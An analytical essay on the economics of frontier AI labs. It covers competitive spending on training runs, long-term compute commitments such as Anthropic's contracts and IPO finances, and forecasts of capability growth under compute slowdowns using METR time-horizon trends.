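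The payoff of a training run depends on how much the lab's model improves and, if the lab has rivals, on which model is best. Fogelson and colleagues note that in a winner-take-all contest, even the smallest advantage wins the whole reward, so labs can still earn very different amounts as their models converge on a measure of performance. Some customers do favor the best model. Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, says that he and many others still pay for the most intelligent model even though open ones have improved.

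A simple game shows how this affects spending. Suppose two labs compete for $10 billion of gross profit, before training costs. A small training run costs $1 billion and a large one $3 billion. The large run makes a slightly better model but brings no new money into the market, so its absolute return is zero. The labs split the market evenly if their models are equally good; otherwise, the lab with the better model takes 80 per cent.

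| | Rival does the small run | Rival does the large run |
|---|---|---|
| Lab does the small run | $4 billion | $1 billion |
| Lab does the large run | $5 billion | $2 billion |

Each figure is the lab's own profit. Whatever the rival does, the lab earns $1 billion more by choosing the large run. The same is true for the rival, so both choose it and each earns $2 billion, half of what it would have earned if both had held back. Neither lab is making a mistake, because a lab that held back alone would earn even less.

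The labs can do even worse if they can choose among more than two sizes of training run. Coming first is worth $6 billion more than coming second, so each lab keeps having a reason to spend slightly more than the other. In the all-pay auction, the standard model of such contests, two equally matched rivals spend an average of $6 billion between them. Each can then expect to earn only $1 billion, the same as if it had settled for second place. Customers do rather well, since the labs' spending gives them better models.

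All of this depends on how strongly customers respond to a small lead. If the better model took less than 70 per cent of the market, both labs would prefer the small run. Leading is also worth less if cheap models can do most of the work. Willison reported in October 2026 that Kimi K3.1 Pro cost half as much as Claude Opus 5.5 and scored 55 on Artificial Analysis's main index, against 58 for Opus. Cloutier and colleagues describe a widespread fear that models will become interchangeable, which would be disastrous for the leading labs' margins. Thompson (2026), in *Who's Afraid of Chinese Models?*, expects those labs to be fine.

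The value of a lead depends heavily on how much work only the best model can do. Mozilla estimates that, with open models 4.4 months behind, the best closed model can handle tasks 1.74 times as long as the best open one can. Both can handle tasks of under eight hours, so buyers who need only those tasks done have little reason to pay for the lead, however large it is on longer ones.

### The case for following

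Lambert describes open models as perpetually catching up. The price of a task falls steeply once an open model can do it, but by then the closed models can do something more valuable. Each advance therefore keeps its special value for about as long as the followers' lag. Suppose that each month of progress lets the leader do new tasks that earn it $100 million a month until a follower can do them too. With a four-month lag, the leader always has four months' worth of these tasks to itself and earns $400 million a month from them. If the lag halves, so does this income, whatever happens to the gap in loss.

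A lab can also decline to lead. If everyone's efficiency improves 3.9-fold a year, as in the meek-models paper, a lab that waits can train the same model for less:

saving = cost of the run × (1 − 3.9^(−m/12))

where m is the number of months it waits. The table applies this to a run that costs $1 billion today.

| Months of waiting | Saving | Monthly profit from leading that would justify going first |
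|---|---|---|
| 3 | $290 million | $96 million |
| 6 | $495 million | $82 million |
| 12 | $745 million | $62 million |

Waiting saves more when the run is expensive, but it also loses more when the lab has many customers. Sevilla and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's gross profit averaged about $500 million a month during the four months when GPT-5 was its leading model. If even a fifth of that came from having the newer model early, OpenAI was right not to delay a $1 billion run. A lab with few customers should usually wait. For a $10 billion run, the monthly profit from having the model early would have to be ten times higher to justify not waiting, and few companies would earn that much.

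If distillation cut the remaining cost to a third, a follower could match the $1 billion model after six months for about $170 million. It could compete on price for routine work, where Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) predicts that open models will gain ground. Customers can also wait for smaller models to catch up. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched frontier performance within a year.

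But cheaper rivals depend on the leaders' progress. If every lab waited, there would be fewer new methods to copy and no stronger model to learn from, and costs would fall more slowly. Leaders can deliberately have the same effect by keeping their best models to themselves or selling them only to chosen customers. tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, divide the Chinese labs' capability into a homegrown part and a part derived from American labs through distillation, smuggled chips and other routes. They ask how large the gap would be if the leaders slowed down. It can't be inferred from the present lag of a few months, which was measured while the leaders were moving fast and selling access to most of what they built.

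A lab that waits also gets less practice at very large runs and less of the user feedback that Lambert expects closed labs to train on. A lab that has already contracted for years of compute will find it hard to switch to following, because it has to pay for the chips whether or not it uses them to lead.

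## Committing to compute years before the returns are known

A lab has to commit to chips, power and buildings well before it needs them. In a February 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Dario Amodei said that building or reserving a data centre takes a year or two. *Anthropic's quarterly revenue jumps to $17B, losses grow ahead of IPO* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that Anthropic normally books capacity 12 to 18 months ahead. The contracts last much longer than the wait. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, lists a 20-year lease on about 401 megawatts at a campus in Kentucky among the company's deals. GPT-5 was OpenAI's leading model for four months, and at that pace one such lease could outlast dozens of models.

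The lab therefore has to forecast demand well in advance, and its errors compound. If it orders compute for tenfold yearly growth and revenue grows only fivefold, it will have twice the capacity it needs after one year and four times after two.

### Being wrong by a year

Amodei illustrated the danger with round numbers. Anthropic's revenue had been growing tenfold a year and was running at about $10 billion a year at the start of 2026. If that growth continued, the yearly rate would reach $100 billion by the end of 2026 and $1 trillion by the end of 2027. To match it, Anthropic would have to order $1 trillion of compute a year for five years. Amodei said the company would then go bankrupt even if its revenue reached $800 billion. Fivefold yearly growth would bring revenue to only $250 billion, and tenfold growth that came a year late would bring it to only $100 billion.

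Amodei was fairly confident that extremely capable AI would arrive within a few years, but much less sure how soon customers would pay for it. He thought the delay could be one or two years, or possibly even five. So Anthropic ordered less compute than tenfold growth would require, and accepted that it might have to turn customers away. Amodei had said at a conference in December 2025 that the company plans around a growth scenario near the 10th percentile of its forecasts, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026).

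That sounds timid for someone with Amodei's expectations, but a standard model of ordering under uncertainty, the newsvendor problem, can justify it. The best order is enough to meet demand at this percentile of the forecast:

u / (u + o)

Here u is the loss per dollar of capacity the lab turns out to lack, and o is the loss per dollar of capacity it turns out not to need. In another of Amodei's examples, each dollar of compute used to serve customers brings in $3 of revenue, so each missing dollar of compute costs the lab $2 of profit. The table assumes that the lab can fix a shortage after a year, but unneeded capacity stays idle for the whole contract.

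| Illustrative contract | Loss per dollar lacking | Loss per dollar idle | Best percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| One year | $2 | $1 | 67th |
| Five years | $2 | $5 | 29th |
| Five years, with short-term compute on sale at a 50% premium | $0.50 | $5 | 9th |

A lab has reason to order less compute when contracts are long and when it can buy more later. If demand is only a year late, an idle dollar in the last row costs $1 instead of $5, and the best order rises to the 33rd percentile. The formula leaves out the risk of bankruptcy, which is a reason to order less. It also assumes that short-term compute will be available when everyone wants it. If it isn't, the lab should order more.

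### What Anthropic has signed

Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public on 26 October 2026 and added its third-quarter results a week later. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* that revenue was $16.96 billion, about 12 times that of a year earlier. The company still made an operating loss of $567 million, after an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter.

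Anthropic's net loss for the first nine months was much larger, at $104 billion, according to MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026), but it has little to do with compute. Most of it comes from notes that convert into shares. When the company's valuation rises, the notes become worth more, and the company records the increase as a loss although it pays out no cash. This charge made up $72.4 billion of the $80.7 billion net loss in the first half, according to Nolan's *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (2026). The operating loss for the nine months was only $1.26 billion.

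The third-quarter operating loss came partly from ordering too little compute in advance. Anthropic spent $5.0 billion on short-term compute, which it said cost significantly more than compute under its multi-year contracts. The company didn't disclose the premium, but if it was more than about 13 per cent, buying the same compute in advance would have avoided the loss. The quarter's expenses also included a $2.0 billion non-cash charge for matching employees' donations.

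Demand had grown about as fast as Amodei thought too risky to plan for. Third-quarter revenue was $68 billion on an annualized basis, and one more quarter of 47 per cent growth would take it to almost exactly the $100 billion in his example. One good year does not show that the caution was a mistake, since the company had to commit to compute before it knew how fast demand would grow.

By the time of the November filing, Anthropic had agreed to purchases and leases worth about $895 billion, nearly all for compute and infrastructure. An amendment on 10 November raised the total to $900.9 billion and gave the schedule below, which EconoTimes reported.

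| Period | Commitments | Average per year |
|---|---|---|
| October 2026 to September 2027 | $70.7 billion | $71 billion |
| October 2027 to December 2030 | $380.9 billion | $117 billion |
| 2031 to 2045 | $449.3 billion | $30 billion |

The total equals about 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate, but that comparison makes the burden look heavier and further off than it is. Half the money is due after 2030, when payments average less than half of current revenue a year. The danger is in the roughly three years from late 2027.

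Anthropic's customers have committed to spend far less than Anthropic has. Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that about 80 per cent of the company's first-half revenue came from businesses that pay for what they use, and many can cut back or leave with little notice. In June, Anthropic had about $10.8 billion of contracted revenue still to deliver, equal to 15 per cent of its own commitments that fall due in the next 12 months. "We must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly," the company told investors.

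### A stress test

According to *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026), compute and infrastructure took 55 per cent of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, and the company came close to breaking even. To illustrate how fast revenue has to grow to pay for these commitments, suppose that Anthropic can keep spending 55 per cent of revenue on compute, that it signs no further contracts, and that revenue grows steadily from the third-quarter rate.

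| Yearly revenue growth | Revenue, October 2026 to December 2030 | 55% of that revenue | Compared with the $452 billion due |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $1,924 billion | $1,058 billion | $606 billion more |
| 50% | $810 billion | $445 billion | $6 billion less |
| 25% | $494 billion | $272 billion | $180 billion less |
| None | $288 billion | $159 billion | $293 billion less |

To meet the schedule, Anthropic's revenue would have to grow by about 50 per cent a year. Growth of 38 per cent would be enough if the company could spend 70 per cent of its revenue on compute, but it would need 68 per cent if it could spend only 40 per cent.

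Even at 50 per cent, the bills come due before the money arrives. If the payments between October 2027 and the end of 2030 are spread evenly, Anthropic falls about $75 billion behind by September 2029 and then catches up. A company whose forecast is correct can therefore still fail before it catches up.

Anthropic covers that gap with savings. It had $131 billion on hand before its public offering, by Mowshowitz's account. The offering raised a record $81.3 billion, and the shares began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). If all the proceeds went to the company, the total is about $212 billion.

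If growth halves from 50 to 25 per cent, the shortfall uses up $180 billion of the $212 billion. Anthropic survives to 2031 but has little left for anything else. With no growth, it runs out of money around 2029 unless it cuts other costs, gets out of some contracts or raises more. Halving the company's actual growth would be much less serious, because revenue rose 47 per cent in the third quarter alone, and half that quarterly rate would still more than double revenue in a year.

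This is only partly reassuring, because revenue depends on price as well as usage. If competition halved the price of tokens, usage would have to double to keep revenue level. Anthropic will also sign more contracts, and each one raises the growth it needs. Mowshowitz expects it to need more compute than it has committed to.

Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at PitchBook, cites a projection that Anthropic's revenue will reach up to $200 billion in 2028, according to Morningstar's *Anthropic's IPO will be huge—and risky*. Growth of 50 per cent a year would bring in about $146 billion that year, so revenue could fall somewhat short of $200 billion and still match that growth rate. Rolfes also estimates that Anthropic's value could fall from $1.42 trillion to $1.27 trillion if it spends more than $600 billion on AI resources before 2031 and revenue doesn't keep up. A drop of about a tenth seems small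 for a scenario that could exhaust the company's cash.

### When training disappoints, and when customers do

Diminishing returns to training threaten these contracts less than one might expect, because most of the capacity can also serve customers. In Amodei's example, a lab pays $100 billion a year for compute and plans to use half for training and half for inference. The inference half supports $150 billion of revenue, so the lab makes a profit of $50 billion. The next table extends the example to cases where one or both uses fall short of expectations.

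| Outcome | Compute serving customers | Revenue | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| As planned | $50 billion | $150 billion | $50 billion |
| Training disappoints, and customers want more | $70 billion | $210 billion | $110 billion |
| Demand is half what the lab expected | $25 billion | $75 billion | −$25 billion |
| Both disappoint | $25 billion | $75 billion | −$25 billion |

If training yields less than expected, the lab can move $20 billion of compute to customers and earn more than it planned. If there are no extra customers, it still makes $50 billion, since revenue was already paying for the training. If demand is lower than expected, the lab has $75 billion of compute left for research and can train a better model, but it has no revenue to pay for it. In the last row, that research also brings little improvement.

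The same reasoning explains why Amodei doesn't expect a lab to put nearly all its compute into training. Raising the share from 50 to 70 per cent multiplies training compute by 1.4, which cuts the reducible loss by about 5 per cent under the Chinchilla exponent. This costs $20 billion a year, and Amodei suggests that the money might be better spent on serving customers or hiring engineers.

But the two risks are partly linked over a ten-year contract. If a lab's models stop improving, cheaper rivals have time to catch up, and the lab then has to cut prices. Weak returns to training can therefore lead to weak demand a year or two later, while the lab is still paying for the same buildings.

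### Contracts that keep options open

Anthropic has agreed to minimum spending with Google, Amazon and Microsoft, and Zinner notes that it owes the money "regardless of actual usage". The minimums are $121.3 billion for Google, $110.0 billion for Amazon and $44.9 billion for Microsoft. The Google and Microsoft agreements run until mid-2033 and the Amazon agreement until April 2036. Anthropic can end these agreements only if the supplier seriously breaches them and fails to fix the breach, although it can drop Microsoft capacity that is never delivered.

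Anthropic's deals with SpaceXAI, worth up to $120.5 billion, are much less binding, because either side can cancel on 90 days' notice after fixed periods that end in January and March 2027. At full capacity the deals cost about $3.1 billion a month, so cancelling would save Anthropic about $37 billion a year. That is nearly a third of the average yearly commitment for late 2027 to 2030, if the schedule counts the deals in full. But in a boom, SpaceXAI could cancel to look for a tenant who would pay more, just when Anthropic needed the capacity most.

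**Shorter leases.** Suppose a one-year compute lease costs 50 per cent more per year than a five-year one. Capacity priced at $1 a year on the five-year lease costs $5 in total, even if the lab stops needing it. Renting the same capacity one year at a time costs $7.50 if the lab needs it for all five years and $1.50 if it needs it for only one. If those are the only two possibilities, the short lease is cheaper on average when the chance of needing all five years is below about 58 per cent. A sensible lab would use long leases for demand it is confident about and short ones for the rest.

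A lab that has the right to sublet unused capacity loses only the difference between what it pays and what the new tenant pays. This helps a lot if the lab has lost customers to a rival, because the rival will want the chips, but much less if demand is weak everywhere, because every lab will then be trying to sublet at once.

A lab can reduce its risk by building in stages. It might spend $10 billion on land, power and buildings now, and decide a year later whether to buy $30 billion of chips. If there is a one-in-four chance that it will no longer want the chips, waiting saves an average of $7.5 billion, minus whatever the lab loses by opening later. Anthropic has a partly flexible arrangement for Google's TPU chips, with delivery between 2028 and 2031. It expects to pay $125 billion to $150 billion, depending on price, how much capacity arrives and how it is deployed. But Anthropic is also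 moving towards building its own data centres, which would leave it with more of the risk.

**Passing risk to suppliers.** According to Cape Fear Advisors, a separate company that buys Google's chips and leases them to Anthropic has about $35 billion of debt, of which the chip designer Broadcom guarantees $29 billion. If Anthropic stopped paying, Broadcom could bear much of the loss. Other supplier finance only delays payment. Broadcom has agreed to a $42 billion line of notes to fund Anthropic's chip rent, with 9 per cent interest that compounds instead of being paid in cash (Rijo 2026, *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*). At that rate, $10 billion of rent becomes a debt of $15.4 billion after five years.

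A supplier's funding may also disappear when the lab most needs it. Google has promised up to $20 billion more, but can defer money tied to revenue targets if Anthropic misses them. Amazon will provide a further $15 billion in stages as Anthropic reaches compute capacity milestones. Zinner points out that some of the same companies sell to Anthropic, own its shares and lend it money, so a slump would hurt them in several ways at once.

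A lab can also pass some of the risk to its customers. Kahn reports that Anthropic has been offering businesses lower token prices in return for fixed minimum spending over several years. These commitments are the closest match to Anthropic's own obligations, but so far they cover only a small part of them. Selling shares also protects a lab, because shareholders can't demand their money back in a bad year.

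### OpenAI and the cloud companies

OpenAI's compute and revenue both grew about tenfold from 2023 to 2025, according to its finance chief, Sarah Friar. That record is weak evidence of whether its orders for later years will match demand as well. Amodei told Patel that Anthropic was spending somewhat less than some competitors, and that some of them seemed not to understand the risks they were taking. He did not name them.

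The large cloud companies have old, profitable businesses to fall back on and can rent a data centre to someone else if one lab leaves. They are also raising large sums. Google announced plans to raise $80 billion for its AI expansion, according to Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026), nearly as much as Anthropic's record offering raised.

Cloud companies also share the risk that demand will fall short. Anthropic has committed to pay Amazon, Google and Microsoft at least $276 billion in total, but they will receive it only if Anthropic can pay. A cloud company that counts this money as certain has taken on much of the lab's uncertainty about demand.

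### Too much or too little

Patel argued in the interview that Amodei's caution didn't fit Amodei's own forecasts. If a data centre full of geniuses is one to three years away, a lab should want as much compute as it can get. If established companies were slow to hire the AI systems, the systems could start their own companies or work on improving AI. Human wages total about $50 trillion a year, so doing even a small share of human work would pay for an enormous amount of compute. Patel added that a lab would also gain from buying more compute if its competitors bought more.

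Amodei replied that nobody could supply that much compute anyway, and that a lab that went bankrupt a year before the geniuses arrived would get nothing from them. His reply is convincing about a single company's order, but less so about whether the world is building too little, because other investors could buy and use a bankrupt lab's data centres.

Anthropic's results support Patel more than they support fears of a glut, at least for 2026. The company ran short of compute and paid a premium for more. Investors who had seen its compute commitments still bought the shares at $83, and the price opened at $111.50, briefly valuing the company at more than $2 trillion (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*). The shares closed just above $97 (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*). A first-day price is weak evidence about demand in 2029,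 but it makes raising more money easier.

One argument that labs are spending too much is based on their costs. CBINEWS's *Anthropic招股书里被忽略的风险* (2026) contends that Anthropic's list of 88 risk factors omits the most dangerous one, diseconomies of scale, in which a company's average cost per unit rises as it grows. On this view, each new model needs more expensive chips and rarer expertise, until tokens cost more than customers will pay.

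This claim is different from diminishing returns to training, because an extra dollar of training can buy less and less improvement while the cost of serving each customer falls. The cost of reaching a given level of performance has been falling several-fold a year, the opposite of what CBINEWS predicts. Anthropic's compute bill also fell as a share of revenue, from about 200 per cent in the first half of 2025 to 55 per cent a year later. However, that happened because revenue outgrew the capacity Anthropic had already bought, and it would reverse if growth stopped.

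Amodei's own figures provide a better argument. He estimated that the industry would build 10 to 15 gigawatts of capacity in 2026, that this figure would roughly triple each year, reaching about 100 gigawatts in 2028, and that each gigawatt costs $10 billion to $15 billion a year. The 2028 capacity alone would cost $1 trillion to $1.5 trillion a year. But in the slowest scenario Amodei considers plausible, revenue is only in the low hundreds of billions that year and doesn't reach the trillions until 2030. He seems to mean revenue for the whole industry. If so, even with the technology arriving on time, somebody would have to cover a gap of many hundreds of billions of dollars a year for about two years.

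## Forecasting capability when returns to scale diminish

Anyone who extends a trend line into the future assumes that whatever produced the trend will keep growing. This matters in AI because the inputs have grown exponentially. Suppose a score rises by 15 points for each tenfold increase in compute, and compute grows tenfold every year.

| Year | Compute | Score | Extra compute for the latest 15 points |
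|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100 | |
| 1 | 10 | 115 | 9 |
| 2 | 100 | 130 | 90 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 145 | 900 |

A chart of score against year shows a straight line, but it doesn't show that the third step took a hundred times as much extra compute as the first. If compute growth then falls to threefold a year, the score will rise by only about 7 points a year, even though the return to compute hasn't changed.

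### Splitting a trend into its causes

A forecaster can allow for this by treating the trend as a sum of parts. METR's time horizon has grown exponentially, so the natural unit for it is doublings per year:

doublings per year = d × (log2 g_C + log2 g_A) + m

Here g_C is the yearly growth in training compute, g_A is the yearly gain from algorithmic progress, and d is the percentage rise in time horizon for a 1 per cent rise in effective compute. The last term, m, covers new training methods, such as RL on long reasoning, whose gains add to those from the steady improvement in efficiency. Dividing 12 by the total gives the doubling time in months. The forecaster then works in four steps.

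1. Measure how fast each part grew over the same years as the trend.
2. Check whether the parts add up to the trend, and find out what might explain any remainder.
3. Forecast each part separately. Compute depends on chips and money, algorithms depend on experiments and researchers, and a new training method may have only so much cheap scaling in it.
4. Add the forecasts back together.

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates that d is about 0.454. With that value, if training compute grows 4.5-fold and algorithms improve threefold each year, the time horizon doubles every 7.0 months. This matches the trend METR measured for 2019 to 2025, so m accounts for little of the growth over the period as a whole.

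The same number means that each doubling took 4.6 times as much effective compute as the one before. Ten doublings, roughly the progress of those six years, multiplied the effective compute required by about four million.

### Why slower compute might slow everything else

Whitfill and colleagues argue that a compute slowdown would also slow algorithmic progress, because labs find better algorithms by running experiments, which need compute. They therefore consider the simplest forecast of a slowdown, which lowers only g_C, too optimistic.

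Their model has two equations. In the first, the time horizon depends only on effective compute, A × C, where A is the efficiency of methods. In the second, efficiency improves through research:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

E is the compute spent on experiments, λ measures how much extra experiments help, and β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. Dividing both sides by A shows that the growth rate of efficiency is proportional to E^λ / A^β. As A rises, that fraction shrinks unless E rises as well. In the long run, efficiency therefore grows at λ/β times the growth rate of experimental compute. (This ratio is the long-run return to research that Cunningham and colleagues put at about 1.)

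If training and experiments keep constant shares of a lab's R&D compute, the two parts of effective compute, training compute and algorithmic efficiency, slow down together. Halving the growth rate of compute then halves the growth rate of the time horizon. These growth rates are logarithmic, so halving one means, for example, going from 4.5-fold to 2.1-fold growth a year. Methods that work only at large scale would tie algorithmic efficiency even more closely to training compute.

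The model holds only if d stays constant as compute grows. Whitfill and colleagues checked this on Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, two families of open models whose developers varied the compute but kept the algorithms nearly the same. A single slope explained about 91 per cent of the variation within the families, and 95 per cent after a correction for models trained on an inefficient mix of model size and data. The largest models fell slightly below the line. The check suggests that a constant d is plausible but isn't a strict test, because it covers only two families and most of the time horizons were inferred from other benchmarks.

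OpenAI's own spending projections, which the press reported in 2025, imply that compute will grow at about its historical rate until 2028 and more slowly afterwards. Under the model, AI systems would then succeed half the time at month-long tasks in 2033, instead of 2029 on the simple trend. They would reach an 80 per cent success rate on these tasks seven years later than the trend implies.

Harder milestones suffer longer delays because they leave more of the journey for the slow period:

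delay = doublings left when the slowdown starts × (new doubling time − old doubling time)

If the doubling time rises from 4 months to 6.6, a milestone three doublings away comes about 8 months late, and one six doublings away about 16 months late. A model's horizon at 80 per cent success is always shorter than its horizon at 50 per cent, so it needs more doublings to reach the same milestone.

Whitfill and colleagues test two changes to the model. Adding human researchers, with staff growing 1.6-fold a year, reduces the slowdown only a little, and halving compute growth still cuts the growth of time horizons by about 45 per cent. Allowing d to fall as compute rises, for which the largest Llama and Qwen models give faint evidence, makes the slowdown much worse. Models then reach 50 per cent success on week-long tasks seven years late instead of two.

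The weakest part of the argument is the claim that compute caused the historical trend. Time horizons and OpenAI's R&D compute both grew at steady and nearly equal rates, but so did staff, revenue and much else. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge that their model also assumes AI systems will not take over the research and speed it up without more chips, so their forecast holds only until AI systems do so.

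### A worked slowdown

Suppose the time horizon is doubling every four months, with training compute growing 4.5-fold a year and algorithms improving threefold. Compute growth then falls to 2.5-fold. If all progress follows compute, the new doubling time is

4 × log(4.5) / log(2.5) = 6.6 months

If algorithms go on improving threefold a year whatever happens to compute, it is

4 × log(4.5 × 3) / log(2.5 × 3) = 5.2 months

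The table converts these into waiting times for a model that starts with a 16-hour horizon.

| What happens after compute slows | Doubling time | To a working month (167 hours) | To a working year (2,000 hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No slowdown, for comparison | 4.0 months | 14 months | 28 months |
| Algorithms keep their pace | 5.2 months | 18 months | 36 months |
| Algorithms slow with compute | 6.6 months | 22 months | 46 months |

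A large cut in compute growth thus delays the working-month milestone by four to nine months, and the working-year milestone by eight to eighteen. Faster research could offset the slowdown completely if it improved algorithms 5.4-fold a year instead of threefold, since 2.5 × 5.4 equals 4.5 × 3.

### What the supply of chips implies

The 2.5 in the example is close to a real worldwide estimate. Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that the computing capacity added each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. In 2023 it grew roughly sixfold, as companies rushed to buy Nvidia's H100 chip. Growth shows some signs of having slowed further since 2024, but they are not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

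Using this figure directly in a forecast as the growth rate of training runs would be a mistake, mainly because it covers every buyer. It also measures new chips rather than the total in use, although the total would eventually grow at the same rate if additions kept growing steadily. Epoch AI estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a range of fourfold to sixfold.

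Training runs can grow faster than the supply of chips because a lab can take a larger share of that supply. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), OpenAI's compute grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025, while the world's stock tripled in 2025. At the end of that year, OpenAI still had 10 to 15 per cent of the world's operating AI compute. Final training runs probably used about a twentieth of OpenAI's compute, or well under 1 per cent of the world's capacity, so the supply of chips did not strictly limit their size.

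The labs can't outgrow the world's total compute indefinitely. If OpenAI and Anthropic together have 20 per cent of it and grow a third faster than the total, their share doubles in about two and a half years and reaches roughly 80 per cent in five. After that, they can grow only as fast as the chip supply. Epoch AI calculates that sustaining fourfold growth would then require more than doubling capital spending every year, starting from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. It doesn't expect progress to stop then, because even flat spending keeps adding chips for years.

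The newest spending figures suggest the slowdown has not yet reached the leading labs. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in November 2026 that compute spending was growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. Chips become about 30 per cent more cost-effective each year, so compute grew faster than spending.

The compute used in final training runs may grow more slowly than a lab's total compute. By mid-2026, Epoch AI knew of no training run larger than Grok 4's, from summer 2025, yet capability had kept rising. A forecast that tracked only the size of the largest run would have missed that progress.

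### The acceleration of 2024

Capability trends sped up in 2024, although the press reported a slowdown at the end of that year. Epoch AI finds that the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) grew about 90 per cent faster after April 2024. It also finds a 40 per cent acceleration in METR's time horizons in October 2024.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) examined four measures. It fitted eight kinds of curve to the early part of each record, from a straight line to one that reaches infinity at a finite date, and checked how well each predicted the following six months. A single straight line did worse on the ECI, on time horizons and on an index of mathematics tests. Separate lines for models with and without reasoning described the data best. Reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as models without reasoning.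 Several other accelerating curves did nearly as well, so the data are not enough to determine how fast progress will be in a few years.

The fourth measure, based on WeirdML, showed no break. WeirdML is a set of unusual machine-learning problems on which a model gets five attempts and no outside tools. It has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so a break could have been missed. But the contrast with the other measures also fits the view that the acceleration is strongest where RL works best. The three measures that sped up consist largely of programming and math problems, whose answers are easy to check automatically.

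The size of the break in time horizons depends on the tasks used. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) raised the number of tasks from 170 to 228 and re-estimated the horizons of 14 models.

| Period of the trend | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 to 2025 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

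Progress since 2023 looks about 20 per cent faster on the new tasks, mainly because older models scored lower and newer ones higher. GPT-4's time horizon fell by up to 57 per cent, while GPT-5's rose by 55 per cent. For the full period, METR reused the old scores of the earliest models. METR thinks the new task set is better but measures something slightly different.

The scale may also be uneven. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed the 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises in step with the logarithm of human time. Tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes were about equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

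The best models crossed that easy stretch between early 2023, when GPT-4's horizon was under 4 minutes, and February 2025, when Claude 3.7 Sonnet's was an hour. Some of the acceleration of 2024 may therefore come from the measuring scale, but not all of it can, because growth stayed fast beyond the easy stretch. The horizon rose from 60 minutes with Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 320 minutes with Claude Opus 4.5 nine months later, doubling about every 113 days.

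Other doubts about the human times seem to affect the level of the time horizons more than their trend. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long people take and for attempts in which they failed. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation. The horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which is about five months of progress at a four-month doubling time. The estimated doubling time could still change if METR gave harder tasks to more skilled people, a possibility that remains untested.

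Few people credit AI assistance for the 2024 acceleration. Popst, a commenter on the Alignment Forum, points out that growth in the ECI sped up at least 18 months before AI coding tools could have helped researchers much. SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science* credits RL and other post-training for OpenAI's gains in this period. People disagree about whether this pace can continue. Popst suspects the acceleration is temporary, because the labs were scaling up expensive methods from a very low starting point.

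A four-month doubling time means the time horizon doubles three times a year, but with d at 0.454, growth in compute and algorithms explains only 1.7 of those doublings. Either the time horizon now responds more strongly to effective compute, with d at about 0.8, or new training methods add about 1.3 doublings a year. The worked slowdown above assumes the stronger response. If the extra doublings instead came from new methods and run out, the doubling time returns to 7 months even if compute growth never slows, and to about 9 months if compute growth also falls to 2.5-fold a year.

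### Anthropic's models since late 2025

A second break appeared at Anthropic around October 2025, and this time AI-assisted research is a serious candidate for the cause. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the main figures from METR's assessment of the company. On Anthropic's version of the ECI, scores have since risen 1.9 times as fast as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

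With every developer's models included, the figure was only 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' are. METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80 per cent of the present acceleration, but thinks other factors probably influenced its beginning. Outsiders cannot check that guess because of the redactions, which Anthropic told METR were meant to remove information that could accelerate other developers.

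Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much research labour would have to speed up to double the pace of AI progress. Progress comes from both better algorithms and more training compute, but researchers' work improves only the algorithms. If compute grows no faster than before, algorithmic progress has to become perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast to double the total. Research also needs experiments, so if labour and experimental compute matter about equally, labour has to speed up by the square of that factor. Allowing for uncertainty about the size and cause of the acceleration, Cotra puts the required speed-up at four to nine times, and guesses that it is about ten times by now because the easier ideas have already been found. Anthropic's staff informally report about 12 times.

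The growth rates in the worked example lead to a similar answer. If compute grows 4.5-fold a year, algorithms would have to progress 3.4 times as fast as before to double total progress, and the square of 3.4 is about 11.

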